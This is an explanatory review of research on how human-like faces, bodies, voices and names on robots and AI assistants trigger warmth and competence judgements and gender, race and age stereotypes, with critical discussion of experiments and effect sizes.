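# How human-like faces, bodies and voices shape judgements of AI, and why designers often avoid them

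## What are warmth, competence and anthropomorphic cues?

People judge robots, chatbots and voice assistants partly as they judge other people, and how a machine looks and sounds can affect their judgement. An anthropomorphic cue is a feature of a machine that resembles a human one, such as a face, a body, a voice, a name or a way of speaking. Warmth is the judgement that someone or something has friendly intentions, and competence is the judgement that they can carry out their intentions. Social psychologists developed both ideas to describe stereotypes of human groups, and researchers who study robots and AI have since borrowed them.

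Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant whether to fix the interest rate on a mortgage. One version of the app shows a glowing orb beside the answer, another shows a woman's face, and a third shows a man's. The same system writes the same answer in all three. A customer who sees the orb can judge the assistant by its answer and by what they already think of banks and computers. The woman's face might suggest someone patient and kind who knows less about interest rates, and the man's face someone who knows the subject well but cares less about the customer. Nothing in the software supports either inference, and experiments do not all agree on whether customers make such inferences.

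The faces in this example are avatars, visible figures that represent an AI system on a screen. The orb is an abstract representation, with no face or body. Human-likeness is a property of the picture: how closely it resembles a human. The bank's designers can increase or reduce it. Anthropomorphism is a response in the customer, who attributes human traits to something that is not human. Either can occur without the other. One person may feel that the orb is listening, while another may see a lifelike face as only a program.

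### Warmth and competence in stereotypes of people

The stereotype content model holds that stereotypes of social groups vary mainly along two dimensions, warmth and competence. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) starts from the idea that people meeting strangers want to know what the strangers intend towards them and whether they are able to do it. In this model, a group can score high on one dimension and low on the other, and each combination brings its own emotion, whereas earlier research had mostly treated prejudice as plain dislike.

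| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Pity (elderly people, disabled people, housewives) | Admiration (one's own group and its allies) |
| **Low warmth** | Contempt (welfare recipients, poor people) | Envy (rich people, feminists, Asian and Jewish people) |

The groups in the table are Fiske and colleagues' examples for the United States at the time. Pity and envy go with the mixed stereotypes, which help people justify or explain a group's status. If people regard a low-status group as kind but incapable, its position looks deserved, and praise for its kindness rewards it for causing no trouble. Regarding a successful group as able but cold lets people explain its success and also resent it.

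High status is supposed to raise a group's competence ratings, because people tend to assume that those with good jobs and money earned them through ability. Competition is supposed to lower its warmth ratings, because people assume bad intentions when one group's gains look like another's losses. To test this, Fiske and colleagues asked 73 students and 38 other adults, recruited in Massachusetts, to rate 23 groups on five-point scales. The raters had to report how American society viewed each group, rather than their own beliefs.

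Across the groups, average status and average competence correlated at 0.98 among the students and 0.97 among the other adults, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Competition and warmth correlated at −0.68 and −0.53. A correlation as high as 0.98 could mean that the two sets of questions measured the same thing. Fiske and colleagues raise this objection and reply that averaging over many raters makes the numbers more stable, and that a prestigious job is different from ability. Within each person's own ratings, which is a stricter test, the link between status and competence stayed strong (0.83 and 0.64 on average), but the one between competition and warmth shrank to −0.22 and −0.11, so the study supports the status half of the theory much better than the competition half.

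The most relevant stereotype for the bank's two faces is about gender. *How Can I Help You?* (Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, 2023) summarises decades of research in which people describe women as more communal (roughly, warmer) and men as more agentic (roughly, more competent and assertive). This research measures people's beliefs and is not evidence of what women and men are like. People also think that women should be caring and men should be assertive, and may think worse of those who are not.

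The pattern varies among groups of women. In the Massachusetts study, students rated housewives about 1.5 points higher on warmth than on competence, but they rated businesswomen 0.9 points higher on competence than on warmth. The same woman's face may therefore call up a different stereotype above a business suit than above an apron. Stereotypes can also change, so a result from 2002 may not hold for users today. Social role theory, which Fiske and colleagues discuss as closely related to their own model, holds that people infer a group's traits from the roles they see its members fill, so beliefs about women and men should change as their work does.

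A theory about the standing of human groups may not fit robots, which have no schooling or salary. But when Perugia, Boor and colleagues (2023) had 120 people rate 80 robots in *Models of (Often) Ambivalent Robot Stereotypes*, they found the same two dimensions, with some robots rated high on one and low on the other. Robots with childlike features such as cartoonish eyes scored higher on warmth and lower on competence, roughly as the model predicts for a harmless subordinate. These findings support applying the two dimensions to machines, but a link between eye shape and warmth does not establish that status and competition produce the ratings of robots.

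### Why people might respond socially to a machine

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University proposed an account called "computers are social actors". In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) claimed that people's dealings with computers, television and new media are "fundamentally social and natural". They argued that people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour because, for almost all of human history, only living creatures, and mostly other humans, behaved socially. On this account, a computer that talks or gives praise triggers those reactions even in a user who knows it is a computer. Reeves and Nass held that this applies to everyone and that thinking about it does not stop it.

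Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether 40 participants would apply gender stereotypes to computers whose only sign of gender was a male or female voice. A tutor computer taught participants about a stereotypically masculine topic, computers and technology, and a stereotypically feminine one, love and relationships. A second computer, also with a male or female voice, then praised the tutor's work. Participants found the praise more convincing when it came in a male voice. They rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative than the male-voiced one about love and relationships, and less informative about technology. The researchers found all three of the stereotypes they tested for. Afterwards, every participant denied that the voices had made any difference and thought it ludicrous to stereotype a computer by gender.

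Forty people is a small sample to split between several conditions, and a later version of the experiment had different results. Jones and Zellou (2024), in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, rebuilt it as an app with current synthetic voices and tested 85 Californian students. The voice's gender made no detectable difference to what the students remembered or how they rated the tutor. A Spanish accent did lower their ratings of the tutor's competence, so they were still responding to the voice as a social signal.

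A more direct challenge concerns politeness. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks how that person did. In 1994 Nass and colleagues reported that people do the same with computers. Participants worked through a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Half of them rated the computer on the same machine, and the other half used an identical machine in another room. With 10 people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original scripts with 132 participants at a Dutch university, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7.

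Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, and a computer that behaved socially was strange and new. On this view, people's social response to a technology fades as it becomes ordinary, and will fade for chatbots and robots too. Heyselaar also mentions that the participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share data over a network. Both new averages are close to the original "polite" score of 5.6, which fits this second explanation, though comparing students thirty years apart gives only loose evidence.

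Other researchers have revised the account in response to this result. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* mentions the failed replication but still predicts social responses to language models, because they are newer than desktop computers and give off richer social signals. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a second revision, in which people who spend a lot of time with such systems gradually develop habits specific to them and stop using the habits they have with humans. Under either revision, the claim that everybody responds socially to any computer, whatever their experience, is hard to defend. The weaker claim is that some cues prompt social responses in some users, and researchers have to test that cue by cue.

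The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory in 2007 that implies such unevenness. It tries to predict who will anthropomorphise what, and when, from three factors. The first is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, and they draw on that knowledge first when an object looks or moves like a person. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which can tempt people to explain a machine's erratic behaviour by what it "wants". The third is the need for company, which makes lonely people more likely to treat an object as a companion.

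The theory implies that replacing the bank assistant's face with an orb weakens only the first factor. A confused or lonely customer would still have a reason to treat the orb as a person. The theory also differs from the Stanford account about what happens in the user's mind. Reeves and Nass distinguished the automatic reactions they described from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious and effortful belief that a thing has human characteristics. In their account, a customer can thank the assistant out of habit without believing that it has human characteristics.

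### The kinds of cue

People judge age, sex, ethnicity and mood from faces. Bodies add further cues through their shape, height, posture and gestures. In the ratings that Perugia and colleagues collected, female-looking robots with features such as eyelashes or feminine clothing scored higher on warmth. A gender cue is a feature that leads people to see a machine as male or female. Common examples are hair length and body shape.

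A voice can act as a human-like cue without a picture. In one early study, the synthetic "female" voice had a basic pitch of 220 hertz and the "male" voice 115 hertz, and listeners responded to the difference although both voices plainly came from a machine. The experiment in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) showed that people also treat different computer voices as distinct agents. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 finding that around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice.

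Words are also anthropomorphic cues. A name can suggest gender, age or nationality. A job title indicates the system's intended role, and if status drives judgements of competence, users should judge an "adviser" more competent than an "assistant". *Talking body* recounts early Stanford work in which people viewed a computer more favourably when the experimenters had called it a teammate. Language style is another cue. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a minimal set of cues to give computers a dominant or submissive personality in an experiment with 48 people.

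Real products use several of these cues together, and so do many experiments. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, for example, compares bundles of cues in an AI presenter of health information. This design can show that the bundle makes a difference, but not whether the face or the phrasing was responsible. An experiment that changes one cue at a time can show which cue was responsible, but it tests something less like a real product.

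### How researchers measure the judgements

In nearly all of this research, participants see or use a machine and rate how well each adjective in a list describes it. The researchers then average the ratings for related adjectives. In the Massachusetts study of human groups, Fiske and colleagues measured warmth with *tolerant*, *warm*, *good natured* and *sincere*, and competence with *competent*, *confident*, *independent*, *competitive* and *intelligent*. Pinelli and colleagues adapted such a list for chatbots, measuring warmth with *trustworthy*, *friendly*, *well-intentioned* and *warm*, and competence with *competent*, *intelligent*, *capable* and *efficient*.

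In 2017, Colleen Carpinella and colleagues published the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, a list of 18 words designed for rating robots. The words are divided into three groups of six. The warmth group includes *happy*, *social*, *compassionate* and *emotional*. The competence group includes *capable*, *reliable*, *knowledgeable* and *responsive*. The third group measures discomfort, with words such as *scary*, *strange* and *awkward*, because robots can unsettle people in ways that warmth and competence do not capture.

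These lists overlap but differ. The robot scale includes *feeling* and *organic* as signs of warmth, though neither word has much to do with friendly intentions. A robot could score higher on that scale because people thought it meant well, or because they thought it had feelings. Two studies that report an effect on "warmth" may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

The word "agency" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In research on stereotypes, it means roughly competence, often with some assertiveness, and is paired with "communion", the term for warmth. In research on mind attribution, or when people credit a machine with a mind, it means the capacity to plan and act, as opposed to the capacity to feel. A warehouse robot that plans its own route but drops the boxes might score low on agency in the first sense and high in the second. Pinelli and colleagues avoided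 the word in their ratings because they thought acting in the world had little relevance to a chatbot. "Competence" is a clearer name for the stereotype dimension, and "mental agency" for the dimension of mind.

Once the ratings are in, the size of a difference matters as well as its existence, because a large enough sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, that is, relative to how widely individual ratings spread:

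$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The statistics of the 1994 politeness experiment imply a *d* of about 1.6, which would put roughly 19 in 20 people in the polite group above the average of the other group. Effects that big are rare in psychology, and a study with 10 people per group can easily overstate an effect. Heyselaar found a *d* of −0.03, using a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. This result is strong evidence against an effect near 1.6, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

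Many experiments vary several things at once, say the gender of a robot's face and the kind of job it does. These usually report partial eta squared, the share of variance a factor accounts for once the variance explained by the other factors is set aside:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to the factor}}{\text{variation due to the factor} + \text{unexplained variation}}$$

The usual benchmarks for eta squared are 0.01 for small, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large. These are much lower than the benchmarks for *d*, but in a simple comparison of two equal groups, an eta squared of 0.06 describes the same result as a *d* of 0.5. If the gender of a face has a partial eta squared of 0.06 for warmth, 94% of the variation that the other factors don't explain comes from something else, including differences between raters.

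## Do people stereotype a machine by its apparent gender, race or age?

Experiments since 2012 suggest that people often stereotype machines by apparent gender and race. There is less evidence on age. Researchers have measured three outcomes: the traits people ascribe to a machine, the tasks they think suit it, and how they behave towards it. A stereotype can affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, a bank customer might find a female-looking assistant kinder than a male-looking one but think both equally able to explain a mortgage. Or the customer might think the male-looking assistant better suited to mortgages but still follow the female-looking one's advice. Most studies measure only traits and tasks, because a questionnaire is enough for that, so much less is known about behaviour.

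### Hair, lips and body shape

The psychologists Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel of Bielefeld University ran one of the early experiments, *(S)he's Got the Look* (2012). According to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*, they asked 30 female and 30 male students to look at images of two robot heads that differed only in their hair and lips. One had longer hair and slightly curved lips, and the other had shorter hair and straight lips. The students rated how well the robots fit 12 agentic traits, such as *assertive* and *dominant*, and 12 communal traits, such as *polite* and *affectionate*. The students also rated how likely they would be to use each robot for jobs such as guarding the house or preparing meals.

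According to the abstract, which the blog Mind Hacks reprinted, the students saw the short-haired robot as more agentic and the long-haired one as more communal. They also thought the short-haired robot was better suited to repairing devices and guarding a house, and the long-haired one to housework and looking after children and elderly people. Eyssel and Hegel suggested that designers could either build machines that defy the stereotype or follow people's expectations to make the machines easier to deal with.

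Hair and lips changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The choice of traits also limits what the result means for competence. Assertive, dominant people aren't always knowledgeable, so the short-haired robot may have looked more forceful without looking more able. Participants were also judging pictures, so saying they would use a robot to guard the house doesn't mean they would actually leave one in charge of it.

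In 2017, Jasmin Bernotat, Eyssel and Janik Sachse reported that changing a robot's shoulder width and waist-to-hip ratio (how narrow the waist is compared with the hips) was enough to change the gender people saw. Designers can't leave out body shape as they can hair, because any robot with a torso has one. People preferred the female shape for stereotypically female tasks, but the male shape did not increase cognitive trust, the belief that something is capable and reliable, or ratings of agentic traits.

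The later journal article, *The (fe)male robot* (Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse, 2019), had a similar result. Participants rated the female-shaped robot as more communal, preferred it for stereotypically female tasks and gave it more trust of both kinds. To the researchers' surprise, participants rated the two shapes as equally agentic and equally suitable for stereotypically male tasks. They thus saw the female-shaped robot as warmer but no less competent, whereas the mixed stereotypes that Fiske and colleagues described for human groups involve a trade-off between warmth and competence.

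One possible reason for the equal ratings is that people held back the negative part of the stereotype, because calling a female robot less capable sounds sexist in a way that calling it kind does not. Bernotat and colleagues found that participants' wish to give socially acceptable answers affected their impressions, as did their sexist attitudes, their own gender and their beliefs about how men and women should be. But this does not show that anyone hid a lower opinion of the female robot.

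Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) found almost the opposite in *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*. They used an AI image generator to make one masculine and one feminine robot, and checked in a pre-test that people saw the intended gender and found the two equally human-like. Each of the 314 people recruited online saw one of the robots. Some also read that it was independent and decisive and never gave up, others read that it was gentle, helpful and aware of feelings, and the rest read nothing about its personality. They all then rated how suitable the robot was for ten tasks on a seven-point scale.

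On the masculine tasks, which included repairing a bike, steering a car and performing surgery, the masculine robot averaged 4.78 and the feminine one 4.29. That difference works out to a *d* of about 0.4, between small and medium. On the feminine tasks, such as caring for a child and providing therapy, both robots averaged 4.06. The personality descriptions shifted ratings nearly as much as the bodies did. The robot described as independent and decisive scored 4.76 on masculine tasks and the one described as gentle scored 4.33, with no reliable difference on feminine tasks.

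In one experiment, a female body helped with feminine tasks but a male body did not help with masculine ones. The other experiment found the reverse. Grassini and colleagues suggest that their robots may not have looked human enough. In earlier work by Parlangeli and others, people thought feminine robots suited feminine tasks only when the robots were highly human-like, but they preferred masculine robots for masculine tasks regardless of human-likeness. People may also picture robots as male by default, which would fit with both robots scoring higher on masculine tasks overall. The choice of tasks could also have hidden an effect, because people roughly agree on what repairing a bike involves but may have very different ideas of what a robot therapist would do.

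The two experiments also varied different features. Bernotat and colleagues changed only the proportions of the torso, so their work is better evidence about body shape. The generated images in the later experiment differed in shape, colour (the feminine robot had pink accents), posture and facial expression. That experiment is evidence about a whole gendered look, which is closer to what a customer would meet in a product.

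The two experiments had different results on trust. Grassini and colleagues averaged people's answers on whether they would trust the robot, like to interact with it and accept its help, and found no effect of either body or personality. But people rated the robots as slightly more human-like when the personality fitted the body (about 2.4 to 2.5 on a five-point scale) than when it didn't (about 2.1 to 2.2), though even the higher scores were low. A robot that follows a gender stereotype may seem more like a person partly because it fits people's expectations of what a person is like.

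### The robot's job

A gender cue may improve people's opinion of a robot in one role and worsen it in another. In *When stereotypes meet robots*, Tay, Jung and Park (2014) had 164 people meet a robot in a laboratory, where it performed security and healthcare roles that a home robot might have. The researchers used nonverbal cues to make the robot seem male or female and extroverted or introverted. Participants preferred the robot when its gender and personality fitted the stereotype of the job.

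An earlier, smaller experiment had a similar result. Tay and colleagues asked 40 people at a university in Singapore to judge a robot security guard, and they found it more useful and acceptable when its gender matched the stereotype for guards. People in both experiments judged a machine they had dealt with, which is an advantage over experiments that used pictures. But both experiments measured acceptance, which is an attitude, and people may accept a robot in principle yet ignore its instructions.

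In the larger experiment, a fitting personality mattered more than a fitting gender. People preferred an extroverted healthcare robot and an introverted security robot. In a more recent study of front-office service robots, which Grassini and colleagues discuss, gender seemed to matter more than personality, and people accepted a cooperative female robot more readily than a competitive male one. Such rankings probably do not generalise, because they depend on how strongly each experimenter displayed each cue. For example, a very boisterous personality would affect people's judgements more than a very faint female voice.

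A machine's job also leads people to expect it to have a particular gender. Pinelli and colleagues asked people about genderless website chatbots in situations designed to be stereotypically male or female. People thought the chatbot should be more masculine in the male situations and more feminine in the female ones. So if a bank removes the face from its mortgage assistant, some customers might still imagine a man.

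### Female assistants and friendliness

Many companies give their assistants a female face or voice. In *Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence*, Nickel and Meyer (2025) studied how this affects social presence, the sense of being in contact with someone rather than operating a device. They divided warmth into sociability (how friendly and likeable someone seems) and morality (how honest and sincere they seem). They used avatars in one study and chatbots in another.

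In both studies, people judged the female agents more sociable, and the more sociable an agent seemed, the more social presence it had, meaning the sense that someone was there. Nickel and Meyer found no similar link from gender to social presence through judgements of morality. This matters for the idea of warmth as a judgement of intentions, because a friendly manner is compatible with bad intentions. An agent can score higher for warmth on a questionnaire because it seems pleasant, without people believing that it means them well.

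Because the researchers assigned the agent's gender, they can say that gender caused a difference in ratings. They can't say the same of sociability, which they measured from participants' own answers. People who felt the agent's presence for some other reason may have called it sociable afterwards. The analysis also found no sign that perceived morality linked gender to presence, which could mean that a female appearance doesn't make an agent seem more honest or that seeming honest doesn't make an agent feel more present.

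*AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) cites evidence that the gender assigned to an AI can influence how willing people are to donate money. Because donating costs people money, it is a stronger test than a rating, but it is only one kind of behaviour and may not predict whether someone follows an assistant's advice on a loan. The paper also reports that people have generally perceived female bots as more human-like than male ones, and that users often give a gender to systems such as ChatGPT that have no explicit gender cue.

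### Childlike robots and older chatbots

Designers can make a robot look young or old. In a study by Perugia and colleagues, people rated 80 robots and judged the childlike ones warmer, less competent and less suited to perform tasks. A company that makes its robot cute to win affection may therefore make it seem less useful.

Perugia and colleagues describe the link between appearance and stereotype as causal, but their evidence is weaker than an experiment that changes one feature at a time would provide. Robots with big cartoonish eyes are often also small and toylike, so people who doubt that they can lift anything may be making a reasonable guess about the hardware rather than applying a stereotype of children. In most experiments in this field, the result may depend on the oddities of one picture, but that is unlikely here because the study used 80 robots.

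Macieira, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Bits and Biases*, tried to trigger the stereotype of older people as warm but less capable. Participants watched a recorded chat in which a chatbot called Dave advised someone on buying a wireless mouse. Only Dave's picture varied between participants. The pictures were illustrations in the first study and realistic photos in the second, with 202 people in each. Participants rated Dave's warmth and competence on nine-point scales and guessed his age.

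| Picture of Dave | Average guess at age | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, illustration | 28 | 5.94 | 6.57 |
| Older, illustration | 59 | 6.01 | 6.49 |
| Young, photo | 27 | 6.20 | 6.68 |
| Older, photo | 45 | 5.63 | 6.27 |

The illustrations made no detectable difference to ratings of warmth or competence. With the photos, people rated young Dave as warmer (*d* of about 0.3), the opposite of what the stereotype predicts. They also rated young Dave as more competent, but not to a statistically significant degree.

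Macieira and colleagues conclude that realistic pictures have a stronger effect on people's judgements, and that the older man in the photo, who looked 45, was too young to call up the stereotype of the elderly. The second point is reasonable, but it undermines the first, because the older Dave's apparent age changed between the two studies along with the realism of the pictures. Realism may therefore not be the reason for the difference. The result was also the opposite of what the stereotype predicts, so it doesn't show that the photos activated the stereotype. Each age had only one picture, and people may have liked one face more than the other.

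A voice can also suggest age. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which students heard an older-sounding AI instructor. Students who identified strongly with their own age group rated it as more credible and motivating, perhaps because they expect professors to be older. Sounding older could help a lecturer but count against an adviser on wireless mice, much as the same gender cue could help a robot nurse and harm a robot guard.

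### Whether people see a robot as having a race

The philosopher Robert Sparrow writes in *Do robots have race?* (2019) that many robotics engineers have not thought about the race of robots because robots have no genes or ancestors. Sparrow argues that race is a social relation. People sort one another into races by skin colour, hair, accent and so on, using categories that vary from place to place and over time. On this view, a robot has a race if people identify it as, say, White or Black and then treat it differently, much as race affects how they treat other people. Experiments can test whether people do this.

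*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarises an argument by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal that because people anthropomorphise machines, they also see them as having a race, which a machine's name, voice or dialect can suggest as well as its colour. Researchers call a robot "racialised as Black" when its colour or features lead people to see it as Black.

Sparrow counted the colours of 125 fairly human-like robots in a research database. Ninety were entirely or mostly white, 16 were mainly silver, and only three were mainly black or brown. If people see white plastic as White skin, engineers have built mostly White robots, probably because they wanted them to look futuristic. But Sparrow points out that the word "robot" comes from a Czech word for a worker or slave, and that stories about robot uprisings grew out of anxieties about slavery. People might therefore associate even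 a white robot in a servant's job with Black or Brown people, in which case counting colours would not show how people see the robots.

### The shooter experiments

The best-known experiment on this question borrowed the "shooter" task from the psychology of policing. In this task, which psychologists introduced in 2002, participants see pictures of men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. They press one key to shoot anyone with a gun and another to hold fire. In the original American study, both Black and White participants were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to hold fire on an unarmed man if he was White. The task measures behaviour, although only key presses, and having to respond in a split second gives people less time to choose an acceptable answer.

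In *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues recoloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot common in research, with the skin tones of real people and mixed them with photos of men. Participants showed bias against both Black men and robots racialised as Black. They were also willing to say what race the robots were, and largely agreed with one another.

Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard objected that the procedure had primed participants to think about race. Participants had rated Black and White Americans before the task began, then judged men and robots in the same series of pictures, and may have carried a habit over from judging the men to judging the robots. Sparrow, a co-author of the experiment, thought this criticism slightly misplaced, because part of the aim is to learn people's conscious attitudes, and someone asked about a robot's race can presumably answer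 "does not apply". That is a fair reply about the questionnaire, but it does not address the reaction times.

Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, tested the objection by removing the human pictures and all questions about attitudes to race, and by asking what race the robots were only after the task. The bias remained among the 106 American participants. They took longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed robot if it was dark, but took equally long to shoot an armed robot of either colour. The effect therefore does not require the kind of priming the critics described. The result for armed robots also counts against the simpler explanation that objects are harder to see in a dark hand, since this should have slowed people down for guns as well.

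The delay was very small. Responses to unarmed robots averaged 638 milliseconds for dark ones and 633 for light ones in the first half of the task, and 627 and 619 in the second half. The effect still counts as medium (partial eta squared of 0.066) because each participant responded to both colours. This keeps differences in people's general speed out of the unexplained variation, so a delay of a few milliseconds can stand out if it is consistent. Robot colour had no detectable effect on accuracy, including how often participants shot unarmed robots by mistake.

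Next, Addison and colleagues added brown robots and two other models, with 312 new participants. The interaction between colour and object was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that a third colour had removed the bias "entirely". That conclusion is too strong, because the *p*-value was 0.073, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and each person did 60 trials instead of 128, which makes the averages noisier. However, the share of people who called the darkest robot Black or African American did fall, from 47% with two colours to 28% with three, when many others called it Latino or Hispanic. Perhaps a choice between only two colours pushes people towards the categories Black and White, and a wider range makes these categories less obvious. In research with pictures of men, by contrast, the bias against Black men remained when psychologists added Latino and Asian men.

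### Comments on robots and choices between them

Outside the laboratory, people have shown more open hostility. In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, Strait and colleagues (2018) analysed YouTube comments on three robots with realistic female faces: Bina48, racialised as Black; Yangyang, racialised as Asian; and Nadine, racialised as White. Commenters were more negative about Bina48 and Yangyang than about Nadine. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report*, Bina48 and Yangyang each attracted over twice as many dehumanising comments as Nadine.

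These people did not know they were in a study, so their comments are real behaviour. But different teams built the three robots, and the videos also differed. Bina48 is a talking head without a body, which may invite mockery. The shooter experiments avoid this problem by changing only the colour, but their task is artificial. Strait and colleagues also found more dehumanising comments about robots than about people, and suggest that racial bias may be stronger towards robots. They compared the robots with celebrities, however, and call for the study to be repeated with people who are not famous.

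In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2025), 421 Americans, with equal shares of Asian, Black, Latino and White participants, saw six versions of a robot that differed only in colour. Four had skin tones, from light to dark, and two were silver and teal. Participants picked one each for a building site, a hospital, home tutoring and a sports field. Silver and teal were popular in every setting. Among the skin tones, people strongly favoured lighter robots for tutoring and for the hospital, where hardly anyone chose a dark one. They chose dark robots most often for construction and sport.

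These choices closely follow stereotypes of human workers, and they concern tasks rather than traits, since people could leave the dark robot out of the hospital without thinking it unkind or stupid. People may also have expected hospital equipment to be pale for reasons of hygiene, although that does not explain why they would choose dark robots for sport. The robots differed only in colour, so the purpose of the study was fairly easy to guess. If anything, that should have led people to hide a bias, so the true preference may be stronger.

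In a second experiment with 617 people, He and colleagues added pictures of human professionals to the scenes. For the building site, for example, some participants saw a Latino worker and others a White one. The pictures shifted participants' choice of robot toward the stereotype. Addison and colleagues showed that bias can appear without priming, but priming can also change people's choices. In a real hospital, the staff patients see every day might have the same effect as the pictures.

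### Chatbots and interviewers with a race

A chatbot can be given a race through text alone. For *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), researchers instructed one companion chatbot to play an assigned race and "naturally bring it up in conversation", and another to have no race and politely avoid the question if a user asked. Any difference in how users judge the two may not be due to race alone, because the first talks openly about its identity while the second is evasive, which users may dislike in itself.

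Users may also wonder whether an avatar is prejudiced against them. Lau and colleagues gave 215 people a spoken job interview with a realistic avatar that used a language model to respond in real time. The avatar was Black or White and male or female, so it shared the participant's race, gender, both or neither. Every participant then received the same rejection. Those whose interviewer was of another race perceived more ethnic bias in the process, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at the avatar's face. Eye tracking measures behaviour, but the extra looking could reflect suspicion, curiosity or unfamiliarity.

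Trust stayed high whichever avatar people had met. But people who shared only race or only gender with the avatar thought the process less fair than those who shared both or neither. Social identity theory, which holds that people favour members of their own groups, would predict that a partial match scores between the two. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that race and gender cues do not work separately. The result needs repeating before anyone designs an interviewer around it, particularly as *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (Biswas and colleagues, 2024), which used pre-recorded interviews, found no overall effect of the avatar's race or gender.

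## Why do other studies find no stereotype, or the opposite one?

In several experiments, a machine's apparent gender had no detectable effect on people's judgements of its competence. In one large experiment, people rated feminine-looking machines as more competent than masculine-looking ones. There are at least five possible explanations. The gender cues may have been too weak, the machine's task may matter more than its looks, stereotypes may have changed, small samples may have given unreliable results, or researchers may not have checked which gender people thought the machine was. Which explanation is right matters for the bank's mortgage assistant. If the cues were too weak, for example, a more lifelike face could bring the stereotype back.

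### An AI manager with and without a face

The largest of these studies is *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026). The researchers ran two experiments, registering their plans in advance, and started from research on human leaders. People tend to expect leaders to be assertive and decisive, and they associate those traits with men, so they may think a woman less suited to lead than an equally able man. Clear evidence of her competence should reduce this bias. Han and colleagues expected the same for AI managers, especially when the manager's decision went against the person judging it.

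Participants played an online game in which they picked out a robber from five similar cartoon characters, first alone and then in a team of three. They believed that an AI manager would assess the team and give the best player a £0.50 bonus, but the winner was chosen at random. Afterwards they rated the manager from 0 to 10 on competence, trustworthiness, fairness, and suitability as a leader and as a teammate. They also rated how willing they would be to work in such a team again.

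In the first experiment, 1,157 participants knew the manager only from a short text, which described it either as a strong problem-solver who took the initiative or as someone who sometimes struggled with complex problems and preferred guidance. Only the pronoun "she" or "he" indicated gender, and a third version used neither. Gender had no detectable effect on any of the six ratings. The description of the manager's ability had a small effect, mainly among participants who missed the bonus. They judged the manager less harshly if the text had described it as competent.

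The second experiment had 1,348 participants, who saw a picture of a face instead of the text. Han and colleagues made the faces by reverse correlation, a technique for finding out what people picture when they think of a certain type of person. A computer adds random visual noise to a single face to make pairs of slightly different images, and people choose the image in each pair that looks more like, say, a highly competent woman. Each choice reveals little, but averaging all the chosen images gives a rough picture of what people had in mind. If they keep choosing images in which the noise happens to soften the jaw, the average will have a softer jaw, while the rest of the noise cancels out.

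The researchers had 152 people choose images for four types: women and men of high and low competence. They then blended the female and male results to make neutral faces. Another 226 people rated the finished faces. On average, they rated the female faces as more feminine than the male ones and the high-competence faces as more competent than the low-competence ones.

Some players thought a "male" face looked feminine or a "female" face looked masculine, so Han and colleagues grouped players by the gender they saw. A face counted as feminine if the player rated it more feminine than masculine. Players who saw a feminine manager rated it as more competent and more trustworthy than players who saw a masculine one. The usual prediction about competence is the reverse, and the researchers had not expected this result. There was no overall difference in fairness, willingness to work in such a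 team, or the two ratings of suitability.

The effects of gender were very small, as these values of partial eta squared from the second experiment show:

| Factor | Effect on competence rating | Effect on trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the player won the bonus | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| Gender the player saw in the face | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Competence level of the face | 0.003 | Not detectable |

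Players' opinions of the manager depended far more on whether it had just given them 50 pence than on whether its face looked feminine.

Han and colleagues add that the advantage for feminine faces appeared mainly when the manager looked highly competent and had chosen the player as the winner, but the evidence for this is thin. When they analysed winners and losers separately, the effect of gender on competence was significant among winners (*p* = 0.012) and narrowly missed significance among losers (*p* = 0.056). Two effects can fall on either side of the threshold without reliably differing from each other. When they analysed all players together, which tests for a difference directly, they found no interaction of gender with either the outcome or the competence of the face.

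### Whether the face made the difference

Han and colleagues conclude that a human-like face makes people judge an AI manager by its gender and give less weight to its competence. Their study's design does not rule out several other explanations.

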